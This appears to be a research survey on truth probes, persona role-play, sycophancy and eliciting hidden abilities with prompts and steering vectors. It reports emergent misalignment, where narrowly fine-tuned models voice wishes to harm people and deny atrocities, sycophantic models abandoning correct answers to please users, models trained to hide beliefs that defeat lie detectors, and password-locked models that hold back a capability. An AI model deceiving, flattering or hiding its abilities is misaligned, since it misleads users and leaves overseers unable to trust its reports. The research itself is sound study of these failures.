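Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could also lead it to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that training on an example strengthens whatever sort of character would have produced it, and that someone who slips vulnerabilities into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless. They note that training on the same code doesn't cause broad misalignment when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, since writing it then shows only that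 the character follows instructions.

In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, emergent misalignment changed what the model treated as true more than playing Darwin did, which one might not expect if it were just a change of character. After training on bad medical advice, their Llama model gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none. Statements denying atrocities rose by 0.29 on the calibrated scale and praise for those responsible by 0.27, although the training data was about medicine. Statements with ordinary factual errors rose by only 0.01. The training also turned the truth direction, to a cosine of 0.58 with the original, but the denials rose even more, by 0.48, when measured with the original probe and scale.

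More training does not explain the difference. A model trained to play Ada Lovelace, with the same number of examples and the same settings as a misaligned model, had a lift of 0.17 and defended 3.3% of its claims, while the misaligned model had a lift of 0.44 and defended 45.8%. This check used only one historical character. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that SFT directs the model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes its worldview. Marks and colleagues' account could fit this result if training that changes the Assistant also changes what the Assistant treats as true, while a temporary role does not.

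The probe result calls for some caution because praise for a dictator is partly a value judgement. A probe trained on plain facts may respond to how favourably the model evaluates such a sentence, or to something else other than its truth.

The 56% rate overstates the behavioural evidence for changed beliefs. The misaligned models defended false claims on all 13 subjects, including simple geography, where the probe's readings had hardly changed. A model that insists on a wrong capital city while its activations still mark the claim as false has become less willing to take back what it appears to have said, which doesn't show that its belief has changed. Sturgeon and colleagues did find that the Llama model defended falsehoods more often than truths (56% against 35%), so this reluctance isn't uniform, but its cause remains open.

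The probe and the behaviour agreed better for the SFT personas. Llama defended about 7% of statements whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was low (0.21) but appeared in 14 of the 15 personas. The probe did not predict which statements within a subject the misaligned model would defend.

### A probe that moves without driving the answer

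Ghosh (2026), in a forum post titled *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, changed the truth direction while the model was answering, which none of these experiments did. Ghosh prompted Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41–89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3–6% by default. Truth probes' scores for these statements also shifted towards "true".

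Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0–13%, so the probe readings alone don't show that the prompt changed the models' answers by changing what they represented as true. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the answer forms. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82–0.94, but it accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. A probe at that position can predict the answer well because the state there already contains the model's choice of word.

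Ghosh's findings are compatible with Sturgeon and colleagues' conclusion that role-play is shallow, although Ghosh's title seems to contradict it. Both found that a persona prompt moves truth probes in the persona's favour, but they measured different things. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far the persona's claims moved relative to other statements, reading the probe at the end of each statement before any answer, and then tested whether the model would stand by the claims. Ghosh tested whether the answer depended on the movement. A shift can be real and selective but still too small, or too weakly connected to the model's output, to produce the reply.

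Suppose a toy model answers "true" whenever this score is positive:

score = 2t + 5e

Here t is the statement's position along the truth direction, and e is 1 if the prompt names a character who would agree with the statement and 0 otherwise. For "The Sun orbits the Earth", t is −1 by default, so the score is −2 and the answer is "false". The scholar prompt raises t to −0.7 and sets e to 1, so the score becomes 3.6 and the answer "true". If researchers return t to −1, the score falls only to 3. The shift in t therefore accounts for only 0.6 of the total change of 5.6, or about 11%.

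Something like e exists in the real activations. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate falsehoods a persona would believe from those it would reject, with 95.2% accuracy. The probe's direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). They didn't test whether this direction affects the model's answers, which could be done by patching it from a persona run into a neutral one. The direction may also partly reflect differences in how the two sets of falsehoods were written.

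For reactivation, Ghosh's result separates the second condition from the third. The prompt raises activity along the truth direction, but most of the behaviour remains when that activity is cancelled, so the prompt produces the behaviour mainly in some other way. Ghosh is confident of the effect in these four families but less sure of the mechanism. The result also covers only linear probes, and backup directions could make the truth directions look less important than they are.

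### What truth probes measure

All of this assumes that a truth probe measures something close to truth. It might instead respond to how plausible a statement sounds or how well it fits the surrounding text. This matters here because a statement like "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" sounds like a textbook sentence. In Llama, such statements scored 0.43 after SFT, with a lift of only 0.05, so they seem to have scored well above the average false statement even without role-play.

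Statements with "not" help test whether a probe tracks truth or only plausibility. Among sentences like "The city of Beijing is not in China", which is false, the true ones are often less likely as text than the false ones, yet truth probes often still sort them correctly. The check is imperfect, since Laubrock's probes sorted negated statements the wrong way round in two base models. Sturgeon and colleagues' matched falsehoods are another safeguard. A third is a version of their statement-by-statement analysis that uses how much SFT changed each statement's score instead of the score itself. This change still correlated with the model's willingness to defend the statement (a correlation of 0.15), which the statement's initial plausibility can't explain.

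Coherence is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a claim about the aether fits a conversation with Darwin better than a random falsehood does. A probe that measured this fit would also produce a protection gap. The encyclopedia-style and mixed biographical facts were meant to test for effects of context, and in Llama they reproduced part of the gap.

The probe may also be less reliable here because the researchers trained it on bare statements but applied it to statements in chat format. On ordinary facts in that format, it ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time at layer 56 of Llama, but performed at chance at layers 24–30. Several results come from layer 30, including the comparison of biographical facts and the 0.12 lift for character training, so the results from layer 56 deserve more weight.

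A persona prompt might change which direction in the model represents truth. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) recomputed the directions for traits such as assertiveness under different persona prompts and found that they depended materially on the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes after fine-tuning but not for prompts, reasoning that a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. If the truth direction also depends on the persona, the original probe could miss part of a prompt's effect. Training a truth probe on neutral facts with the persona prompt in place would test this.

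*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) raises a more general objection. It applies a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski to the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE". If the sentence is true, the probe marks it false and is wrong. If it is false, the probe marks it true and is wrong again. So no probe can be right about every sentence in a language rich enough to describe that probe. Scores between 0 and 1 help with the simplest paradoxes, because a sentence that denies its own truth can consistently score 0.5, but a sentence stating that its own score is below 0.5 brings the problem back. The argument rules out a perfect probe, but it gives no reason to think that a probe fails on claims about the aether or the orbit of the Earth.

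*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* raises conceptual doubts about reading beliefs from activations and reports failed attempts to do so in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that testing a lie detector requires a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says, and that many earlier test models did not meet this standard. They trained 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Across 31 ordinary models prompted to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse.

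A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Their results give more reason to trust probes when a prompt causes the false statements than when training does. The comparison between role-play and emergent misalignment is therefore less secure, because it relies on probe readings from models that training has changed.

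## Telling sycophancy from belief and from ignorance

A persona prompt tells a model which view to express, but a user can have much the same effect just by mentioning an opinion. The model may agree even when the opinion is wrong. This sycophancy has at least three possible explanations. The model may not have learned the correct answer and so rely on the user's opinion. It may have learned the answer but defer to the user anyway. Or it may be playing a character who shares the user's view, such as a like-minded friend.

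The explanations predict different results when researchers change the prompt or read a truth probe while the model answers. The last row of the table covers a model that already held the view.

| Explanation | No opinion in the prompt | User holds the opposite opinion | A third person holds the opinion | Truth probe on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Answers vary between attempts | Follows the user | Agrees about as often, if the source seems as reliable | Unclear |
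| Deference | Correct answer | Follows the user | Agrees less | False |
| Role-play | Correct answer | Follows the user | Agrees less, unless asked to play that person | Mostly false, with a small shift towards true |
| The model's own view | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | True |

Reversing the user's stated opinion shows whether the model is following the user. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a model that agreed with two opposite stances. It agreed 93% of the time when the user wrote casually, as to a friend, but only 5% of the time under neutral wording.

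Deference and role-play are hard to tell apart because persona prompts also leave the readings of truth probes mostly unchanged. But a model playing a like-minded friend should apply the user's opinion to related questions and keep to it regardless of who reads the answer, while a model deferring to the user should be less likely to agree when the user will never see the answer.

### How much ignorance explains

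Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how sure seven models were before anyone disagreed with them. They asked each ten-option question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and computed the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of attempts that chose a given option. H is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 1 if it splits evenly between two. The researchers then gave the model four of the options, let it choose, suggested a fifth option that was wrong, and asked whether it wanted to switch. The table gives the average percentage of switches.

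| Subject | All questions | Certain (H = 0) | Uncertain (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3 | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Medical treatment | 26.6 | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| Economics | 12.6 | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| Business | 19.2 | 16.2 | 29.9 |

On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer 7% of the time when certain and 77% when uncertain. But leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the average switching rates by only two to three points, so ignorance of this kind explains a small part of the switching. Entropy also measures consistency rather than knowledge. A model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and Guo and colleagues did not require the first answer to be right.

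How often models give way to a user also depends on how hard the claim is to check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models almost always stood by well-established facts, but on logic puzzles they gave way more often when refuting the user's answer took more clues. The style of pressure made little difference. Plain repetition got the models to give way 15% of the time, and emotional appeals slightly less often.

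### Whose opinion it is

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, adding a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The stated answer was always wrong, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Some of this agreement probably reflects ignorance, because the figure includes questions that the models also got wrong when no opinion was given. Two of the models, Pythia and OPT, are older base models that do little better than chance on MMLU.

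Agreement with an opinion was 13.6% higher on average when the user held it ("I believe") than when a third person did ("They believe"). This favours deference or role-play over ignorance as the explanation. Agreement differed by at most 4.4% in any model between users who claimed to be beginners and users who claimed to be experts.

Newer and larger models do respond to expertise. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, using only questions that each model answered correctly when asked plainly. A wrong claim from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, changed more answers than the same claim from the user. The user had more influence than a neutral third party. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers chose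 the source's answer more often than the user's.

The researchers also varied whether the user would see the answer and could respond, or only a private grader would see it. The models followed the user's false belief at about the same rate in both conditions. If they did so to win approval, the rates should have differed, but both prompts also told the model that only accuracy would count, which may have weakened that motive in both.

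Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight. This is a fourth explanation, in which the model can produce the right answer but an unsupported claim outweighs it. It also means a model can score well on sycophancy tests by rarely changing its answers. In a comparison that included questions the models had first got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source gave the answer, the rates were 27% and 98%, so Opus 5 also accepted fewer good corrections.

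*BASIL* (2025) offers a way to separate the effect of stating an opinion from the effect of attributing it to the user. It measures a model's log-odds for a claim with no opinion in the prompt, then with a third party's opinion, then with the user's. If the log-odds rise from −2 to −1 and then to 0.5, the opinion itself has added 1 and its attribution to the user has added another 1.5.

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, looked for the user's influence inside Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that are active when the model's reply addresses someone, then steered the models toward and away from those features and ran several sycophancy tests. Steering produced a significant change in the expected direction in 112 of 120 comparisons in the post-trained models, but in only 4 of 64 in the base models. Steering with random features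 at the same strength had no such effect.

Removing these directions usually made the base models worse at working out who was speaking to whom in a group conversation, so the base models did use the directions for something. Post-training seems to have connected an existing direction to a new behaviour, much as fine-tuning did with backtracking in Llama. A prompt that activates the direction can therefore cause sycophancy in the post-trained model without reviving anything the base model used to do.

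The result need not conflict with the private-grader test, because a prompt that promises a private grader is still a message to the model and may leave these directions active. Who the model is addressing also seems to matter little. When Sun and colleagues post-trained Gemma base models with "John" as the label for the user, the models were about as sycophantic towards users with other names as towards John.

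### Inside an agreeing answer

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer at which the user's opinion changes the model's answer. This method applies the model's last step to the state at an earlier layer to show which answer that state would favour. When the prompt included no user opinion, Llama 3.1 8B began to favour the correct answer in layers 16–19. When the prompt included one, the model favoured the user's answer by about layer 19 and never developed a strong preference for the correct one.

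They also patched the state from the plain run into the run with the opinion, which reduced sycophancy by 36%. The reverse patch raised it to 47%. But they patched layer 32, the model's last layer, and a patch that late reveals little about how the opinion changed the answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, patched every layer and added a control. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own and incorrectly after hearing the user's opinion. The control prompts contained no opinion, but the correct option and a wrong one swapped letters, so the model's answer changed for a legitimate reason. Copying the last token's state from a run on the unaltered prompt restored the original letter in the control only from layer 17 onwards, where Llama looks up its answer. In the runs with an opinion, the same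 patch began to restore the original answer around layer 12.

Information about the user's opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model looks up the answer. The researchers traced it to a few attention heads. Probes on these heads' outputs could read the user's answer well but the correct answer poorly. In Llama, disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the answer without naming it, such as by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

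When the user only asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten heads were the same. Several of the others carried the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This is close to the usual picture of a model that has the correct answer but abandons it. When the user states an opinion, however, the opinion seems to direct the lookup to the wrong option, so the correct answer may never form at the last token. The model still has the knowledge, since it answers correctly when asked without the opinion.

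*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models detect the user's mistake even when they agree with it. In each of twelve open models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they responded to right and wrong opinions, and again by how differently they responded to true and false statements. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were on both lists. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%.

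These heads help the model resist wrong opinions, but the experiment mostly covers answers in which it did resist. To show that the model also detects the mistake when it agrees, one would have to look for the error signal in the 28% of cases where it was already sycophantic. Chen and colleagues add that comparing right with wrong opinions probably finds heads that track truth rather than heads that encode the opinion.

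Pandey's evidence on post-training is stronger. Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B share a base model but differ in post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the first to 3.5% in the second, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey also used DPO to reduce a Mistral model's sycophancy from 28% to 2%. A probe for wrong opinions still transferred to false statements about as well as before, with AUC changing by less than 0.026. So training can change how often a model defers without much changing how it represents the error.

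Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared models' agreement with false claims to their agreement with true ones. They ruled out ignorance by using only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. In Qwen3-30B, the activation directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same in layers 2–10 (cosine similarity 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). A third direction, for flattering the user, had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both. Steering along each direction mainly changed the corresponding behaviour.

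A model that didn't know the claim was false, or had fully adopted the user's view, should not separate the two kinds of agreement so clearly. But the two kinds differ by definition in whether the claim is true, so part of the separation may be the ordinary truth direction. The unsteered model also almost never agreed with a false claim on these easy questions, so the direction for sycophantic agreement comes more from constructed examples than from the model's own sycophantic answers.

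*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in on a fact with giving up a neutral stance on a matter of opinion, using replies that the models wrote themselves after a user pushed back. In Gemma 3 12B, the steering vectors for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and a probe trained on facts had an AUC of 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were −0.11 and 0.61. A small rise along a sycophancy direction is therefore weak evidence that a reply is sincere, because the reply may involve a kind of sycophancy that the direction doesn't capture.

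Few studies of model internals test the role-play explanation directly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence by measuring sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training, which many researchers consider the main cause of sycophancy. When Yang and colleagues projected the training texts onto a sycophancy direction, SFT data about personas tended to score highest. This would fit a model that learns to agree by playing roles, but the high-scoring texts also contained many words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure warmth.

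Tests that give the user a biography may also count personalization as sycophancy, as *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out. A model that recommends different books to a retired teacher and a student isn't necessarily flattering either of them.

### When the experimenter makes the suggestion

When a researcher's prompt tells a model that it has a hidden ability, the model may act as if that were true, just as it may go along with any other user's opinion. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let participants work out what an experiment is supposed to show. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) gives an example of leading wording. Models tend to answer "I should go to the restaurant instead of the movie, right?" differently when the two places are swapped.

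Even a mild follow-up can lead a model to change its answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", compared with 15–34% when the user insisted on something false. A neutral prompt for testing an ability should therefore describe the task and the answer format, without mentioning the ability or questioning the model's first reply.

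The next control is a prompt of the same length and tone that makes the opposite suggestion. If the first prompt states that the model has a hidden talent, the second states that tests have found none. If the results shift in the direction of each suggestion, that is evidence of compliance.

In a sham condition, researchers tell the model about a change without making it. For example, if they tell a model that they have switched on a dormant direction, they should add nothing in half the trials. Pandey used a version of this control for fine-tuning, with the same kind of training on neutral examples. This changed the probe's transfer by less than 0.002 in AUC, so training itself did not disturb the measurement.

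Finally, whoever grades the replies should not know which prompt produced them. A grader who has read "your hidden talent is now active" may grade a vague reply too generously, and a language model used as a grader may be sycophantic towards the researchers. The grader should see the replies in random order, without the prompts or any phrases that reveal which prompt was used. An answer key fixed in advance is even better, because grading then requires less judgement.

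The invented chatbot that talks like a sea captain can serve as an example again. Researchers tell it that post-training hid its talent for sensing storms. They show it 100 ship's logs from the day before a storm and 100 from the day before calm weather, with all mention of the weather removed. After each storm log they ask, "You can feel a storm coming, can't you?" After each calm log they ask, "You can feel calm weather coming, can't you?" The chatbot predicts a storm for 90% of the storm logs and 12% of the calm ones, which gives a d′ of 2.5.

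The researchers then ask each question after the other kind of log. The table shows how often the chatbot predicts a storm.

| Log | Question suggests a storm | Question suggests calm |
|---|---|---|
| Before a storm | 90% | 13% |
| Before calm weather | 89% | 12% |

When the questions are swapped, the chatbot predicts a storm for 13% of the storm logs and 89% of the calm ones, and d′ falls to −2.4. Within each column, where the suggestion stays the same, d′ is about 0.05, so the chatbot was basing its predictions on the questions.

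Telling the chatbot that it lacks the talent is a less reliable test. Suppose another chatbot really can sense storms and is asked neutral questions instead of leading ones. When told that it has the talent, it predicts a storm for 84% of the storm logs and 27% of the calm ones. When told that it has none, it becomes cautious and the rates fall to 31% and 2%, but d′ stays at about 1.6. The denial could instead lead the chatbot to play a captain without the talent and guess at random, which would bring d′ down to 0 despite the real ability. The researchers therefore also need a prompt that makes no claim about the talent. If d′ stays high under that prompt and collapses only under the denial, the denial has probably suppressed a real ability.

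## Revealing an ability versus supplying it

A prompt can make a chatbot adopt a persona that claims to sense storms, but it can't make the chatbot's forecasts accurate. Whatever the persona, a model can give correct answers to new, checkable problems only if it can work them out. Success on such problems is therefore strong evidence of an ability. Failure is only weak evidence that the ability is absent, because a persona can also make the model give wrong answers deliberately.

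Bayes' rule quantifies this asymmetry. Suppose researchers ask a model 20 new questions with four options each, and count 12 or more correct as a success. A model that only guesses has a 0.09% chance of succeeding. Suppose also that a model with the ability would succeed under 30% of the prompts the researchers might try, because under the others it stays in character or answers without working anything out. One success then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by more than 300, while one failure multiplies them by only 0.7. Starting from even odds, one failure still leaves a 41% chance that the model has the ability. Ten failures under different prompts would reduce that to about 3%, but only if the prompts failed independently, and they may all fail for the same reason.

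*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) builds a similar asymmetry into its definitions. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. A prompt to imitate a professional translator is reasonable for translating single French words, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. One reasonable prompt that gets good answers is enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but showing that it doesn't would require ruling out every reasonable prompt.

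A prompt's success can mislead in three ways. One is luck, which matters more when researchers try many prompts. If they test 200 prompts on a model that only guesses, there is about a 17% chance that at least one prompt gets 12 or more of 20 questions right. Retesting the best prompt on new questions solves this problem.

The prompt may also leak the answers, either openly, as the dictionary does, or through a hint that rules out some of the options.

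Finally, the model may learn the task from examples in the prompt, as it did in Bigelow and colleagues' label-swapping task. Shuffling the examples' labels helps detect this. If the model does just as well with shuffled labels, the examples mainly showed it the format. If it does worse, it may have learned from the correct labels, or the shuffled ones may have misled it about a task it could already do.

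### How much an intervention can carry

An intervention can supply an ability only if it carries enough information. The table gives upper limits on that information, counting 17 bits for each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 and 16 bits for each number. The last column shows how many answers to four-option questions would fit, at 2 bits each.

| Intervention | Upper limit in bits | Answers that would fit |
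|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 50 tokens | 850 | 425 |
| Prompt of 5,000 tokens | 85,000 | 42,500 |
| One steering vector of 4,096 numbers | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| A set of vectors with 92,000 numbers | 1.5 million | 736,000 |
| Fine-tuning all weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | 128 billion | 64 billion |

So a long prompt can carry more information than a single vector. These limits are very loose, because most of the bits in a vector or prompt have nothing to do with the task. A random vector has as many bits as a trained one but contains no answers. A trained vector can hold no more information about a task than its training data provided.

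A 50-token prompt is too short to contain the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions, but it can state a rule that answers all of them, such as "swap the two labels". Testing on problems that appear in neither the prompt nor any training data guards against memorized answers, but the intervention could still have taught the model a rule that solves those problems.

To test whether an intervention taught the model a rule, researchers can repeat it on a model known to lack the ability, such as one whose training text left out the subject. If this control model also succeeds, the intervention supplied what was needed. If it fails, the original model probably contributed the ability, provided the control model could make use of the intervention. A model with random weights, for example, would fail under any prompt because it can't process language. A steering vector from one model also doesn't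 represent the same thing in an unrelated model, so researchers would have to repeat the vector's whole training procedure on the control model.

Some prompts and vectors lead the model to write out its working without giving it any answers or rules. Each token it writes gives it another pass through its layers, so it can solve problems that it can't solve in one step. In that case the ability belongs to the model, but only when it can write enough tokens to work through the problem.

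### A vector trained without answers

Unsupervised steering, a method from 2024, trains a vector without any examples of the desired behaviour. The vector v has a fixed length R and enters the residual stream at an early layer. Training adjusts it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the method maximizes

Σ ‖h_late(with v) − h_late(without v)‖², with ‖v‖ = R

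where the sum runs over the tokens of the prompt. Random vectors of the same length usually did little more than rephrase the reply.

One experiment used a single arithmetic prompt and the base version of Qwen-1.8B. The prompt's example gave only a final answer, which encouraged the model to skip the working. The model answered 11% of problems of this type correctly. Of 32 vectors trained on the prompt, seven made the model write out its working, and one of those seven raised accuracy to 63% on problems with other numbers.

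The training never rewarded a correct answer, and picking one vector out of 32 adds at most 5 bits of information, so the arithmetic must have come from the model. But the low starting score was partly due to the example in the prompt. An ordinary request to work step by step might have revealed the same ability.

The method also missed a behaviour that the model was known to have. In one test, the same model was fine-tuned to say it loved cheese whenever the first two numbers in a problem were both 0, and at least one of 100 vectors produced this behaviour. But when the model was trained to swap addition and multiplication if the numbers were 4 and 2, no vector produced the swap under any of the settings tried.

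### Turning a base model into an assistant

A larger set of vectors can make a base model behave much like an assistant. The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* trained one vector for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, about 92,000 numbers, and left the model's weights unchanged. Other runs used three vectors per layer, or 276,000 numbers. The runs trained on between 100 and 20,000 conversations from the Tülu project's supervised fine-tuning data.

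Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the results on 25 short tasks for instruction-following, helpfulness, coherence and ending each turn properly. The best sets of vectors came close to the official post-trained model. The steered model called itself an AI assistant. Its main weakness was still ending its turn, and after six to eight exchanges it usually began to write the user's messages as well. Two of the eleven runs produced gibberish.

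The post concludes that the base model already contained the representations needed for an assistant. This is plausible for factual answers, such as the capital of France, because a few thousand general conversations are unlikely to have taught the model many of the facts in the test. It is less certain for the assistant's manner, because the vectors were trained on examples of that manner and had ample capacity to store it. Training vectors on assistant conversations is also a small form of post-training, despite the post's title. Repeating the procedure on a base model whose pretraining text contained no chatbot conversations would show how much of the manner the vectors can supply.

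### Steering a base model to reason

Mathematics gives a stricter test than an assistant's manner, because a grader can check the answers. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models solve problems as well as versions trained to write out long reasoning. Some of these reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on their own answers, and others were distilled, meaning trained with SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model.

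The researchers used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds of step. They then trained one vector for each kind to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token at points where the two models disagreed.

During the test, the base model wrote the solution while the reasoning model read along. Wherever they disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations selected a kind of step, and the researchers added the corresponding vector to the base model. A small trained network set the strength. They measured success as the share of the gap between the two models that steering closed:

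share closed = (steered − base) / (reasoning − base)

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH500 (competition problems).

| Base model and type of reasoning model | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: steered | GSM8K: reasoning | MATH500: base | MATH500: steered | MATH500: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RL | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
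| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 71.5 | 90.7 | 93.4 | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RL | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 45.6 | 44.0 | 94.3 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 |

Steering closed 94% of the gap on GSM8K and 60% on MATH500 for the 32-billion-parameter RL model. It closed about 76% on average across all four RL models and three benchmarks, compared with 11% for the four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation adds or changes the reasoning itself.

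The main objection is that the reasoning model, which can solve most of these problems, helps throughout the test. Venhoff and colleagues reply that with the RL models, steering affected only about 5–12% of tokens, too few to convey the answers. But even that share could leak an answer. In a 500-token solution, steering 60 tokens, with 15 kinds of step to choose from each time, could carry over 200 bits, and specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. Each disagreement could also signal to the base model that its next token is probably a mistake.

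The control experiments are more convincing. In the two RL pairs tested, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Keeping the timing but choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20–28%. Keeping the correct choice but replacing the vectors with random ones lowered accuracy below the base model's. So a warning alone doesn't explain the improvement. The two 32-billion-parameter rows also support this, because the distilled model intervened about twice as often in the same base model but helped much less.

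The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the Qwen base models can carry out many of these reasoning steps when the step and its timing are chosen for them. A prompt might not be able to provide that timing. The evidence that distillation adds new reasoning is weaker, because it rests on a failure to steer, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have been inadequate. But the failure in Llama fits Ward and colleagues' finding that a backtracking vector worked in the distilled version of the same model and not in the base version.

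### Do expert roles improve accuracy?

If a role could release hidden expertise, a model should answer medical questions better when given the role of a doctor. Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) tested this in *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?* with steering vectors for 29 roles. They computed each vector by averaging a model's activations over 128 requests that someone in the role might make and subtracting the average over 128 general requests. The chemist vector may therefore represent the subject of chemistry as much as the character of a chemist.

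They tried the vectors from different layers and token positions on part of MMLU and kept the one that most improved accuracy in the role's own field. The table shows some results for Gemma 2 9B. The changes are relative, so a 10% gain on a score of 50% gives 55%.

| Vector added | Natural science (53% unsteered) | Medicine (70% unsteered) | Mathematics (29% unsteered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | +11.2% | +3.6% | +10.7% |
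| Doctor | +2.6% | +3.0% | +1.2% |
| Nurse | +6.7% | +2.4% | +16.7% |
| Physicist | +8.0% | +5.9% | +9.5% |
| Mathematician | +2.2% | +4.2% | +9.5% |

The nurse vector raised the mathematics score more than the mathematician vector, and the physicist vector raised the medicine score more than the doctor vector. Deleting the politician direction raised the mathematics score by a relative 46%, to about 43%, which was a larger gain than adding any vector produced. These changes don't seem to release expertise in a particular field. The test compared only the logits of the letters A to D, without any written working, and the unsteered model scored barely above chance in mathematics. Some of the changes may have made the model better at this format.

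The reported gains also don't match the stated test set of 87 mathematics questions. The unsteered model would get about 25 of these right, so one more correct answer would be a gain of 4%. The smallest reported gains are 1.2%, which corresponds to one more correct answer on the full set of 287. The scores thus appear to include the questions the researchers used to choose the vectors, which would inflate the gains.

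A separate medical exam avoids this problem. On that exam, the vectors for five medical roles, chosen on MMLU, raised accuracy from 52% to between 53.6% and 55.0%. The gain is a small but real sign of transfer, though testing the sheriff or lawyer vectors on the same exam would show whether it has anything to do with medicine.

Potertì and colleagues also checked whether the vectors that improved accuracy represented their roles. They asked each model what a meaningless symbol stood for while adding a vector at three times its normal strength, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge whether the answer related to the role. The answers related to the role for 30% of these vectors in Gemma 2 9B and for between 6% and 17% in the other models.

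Persona prompts help even less than role vectors. Potertì and colleagues cite a large 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which persona prompts had no effect on accuracy or slightly lowered it. Potertì and colleagues suggest that vectors work better because they change the model's state directly, whereas the model first has to interpret a prompt. But each role vector was the best of many candidates, so a fair comparison would also use the best of many prompts, chosen with the same questions.

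A role can lower a score far more easily than raise it. Instructions to do badly greatly reduced performance in Wang, Qi and colleagues' search experiments, while Poonia and Jain's good-student identity barely helped.

### Models with a known hidden ability

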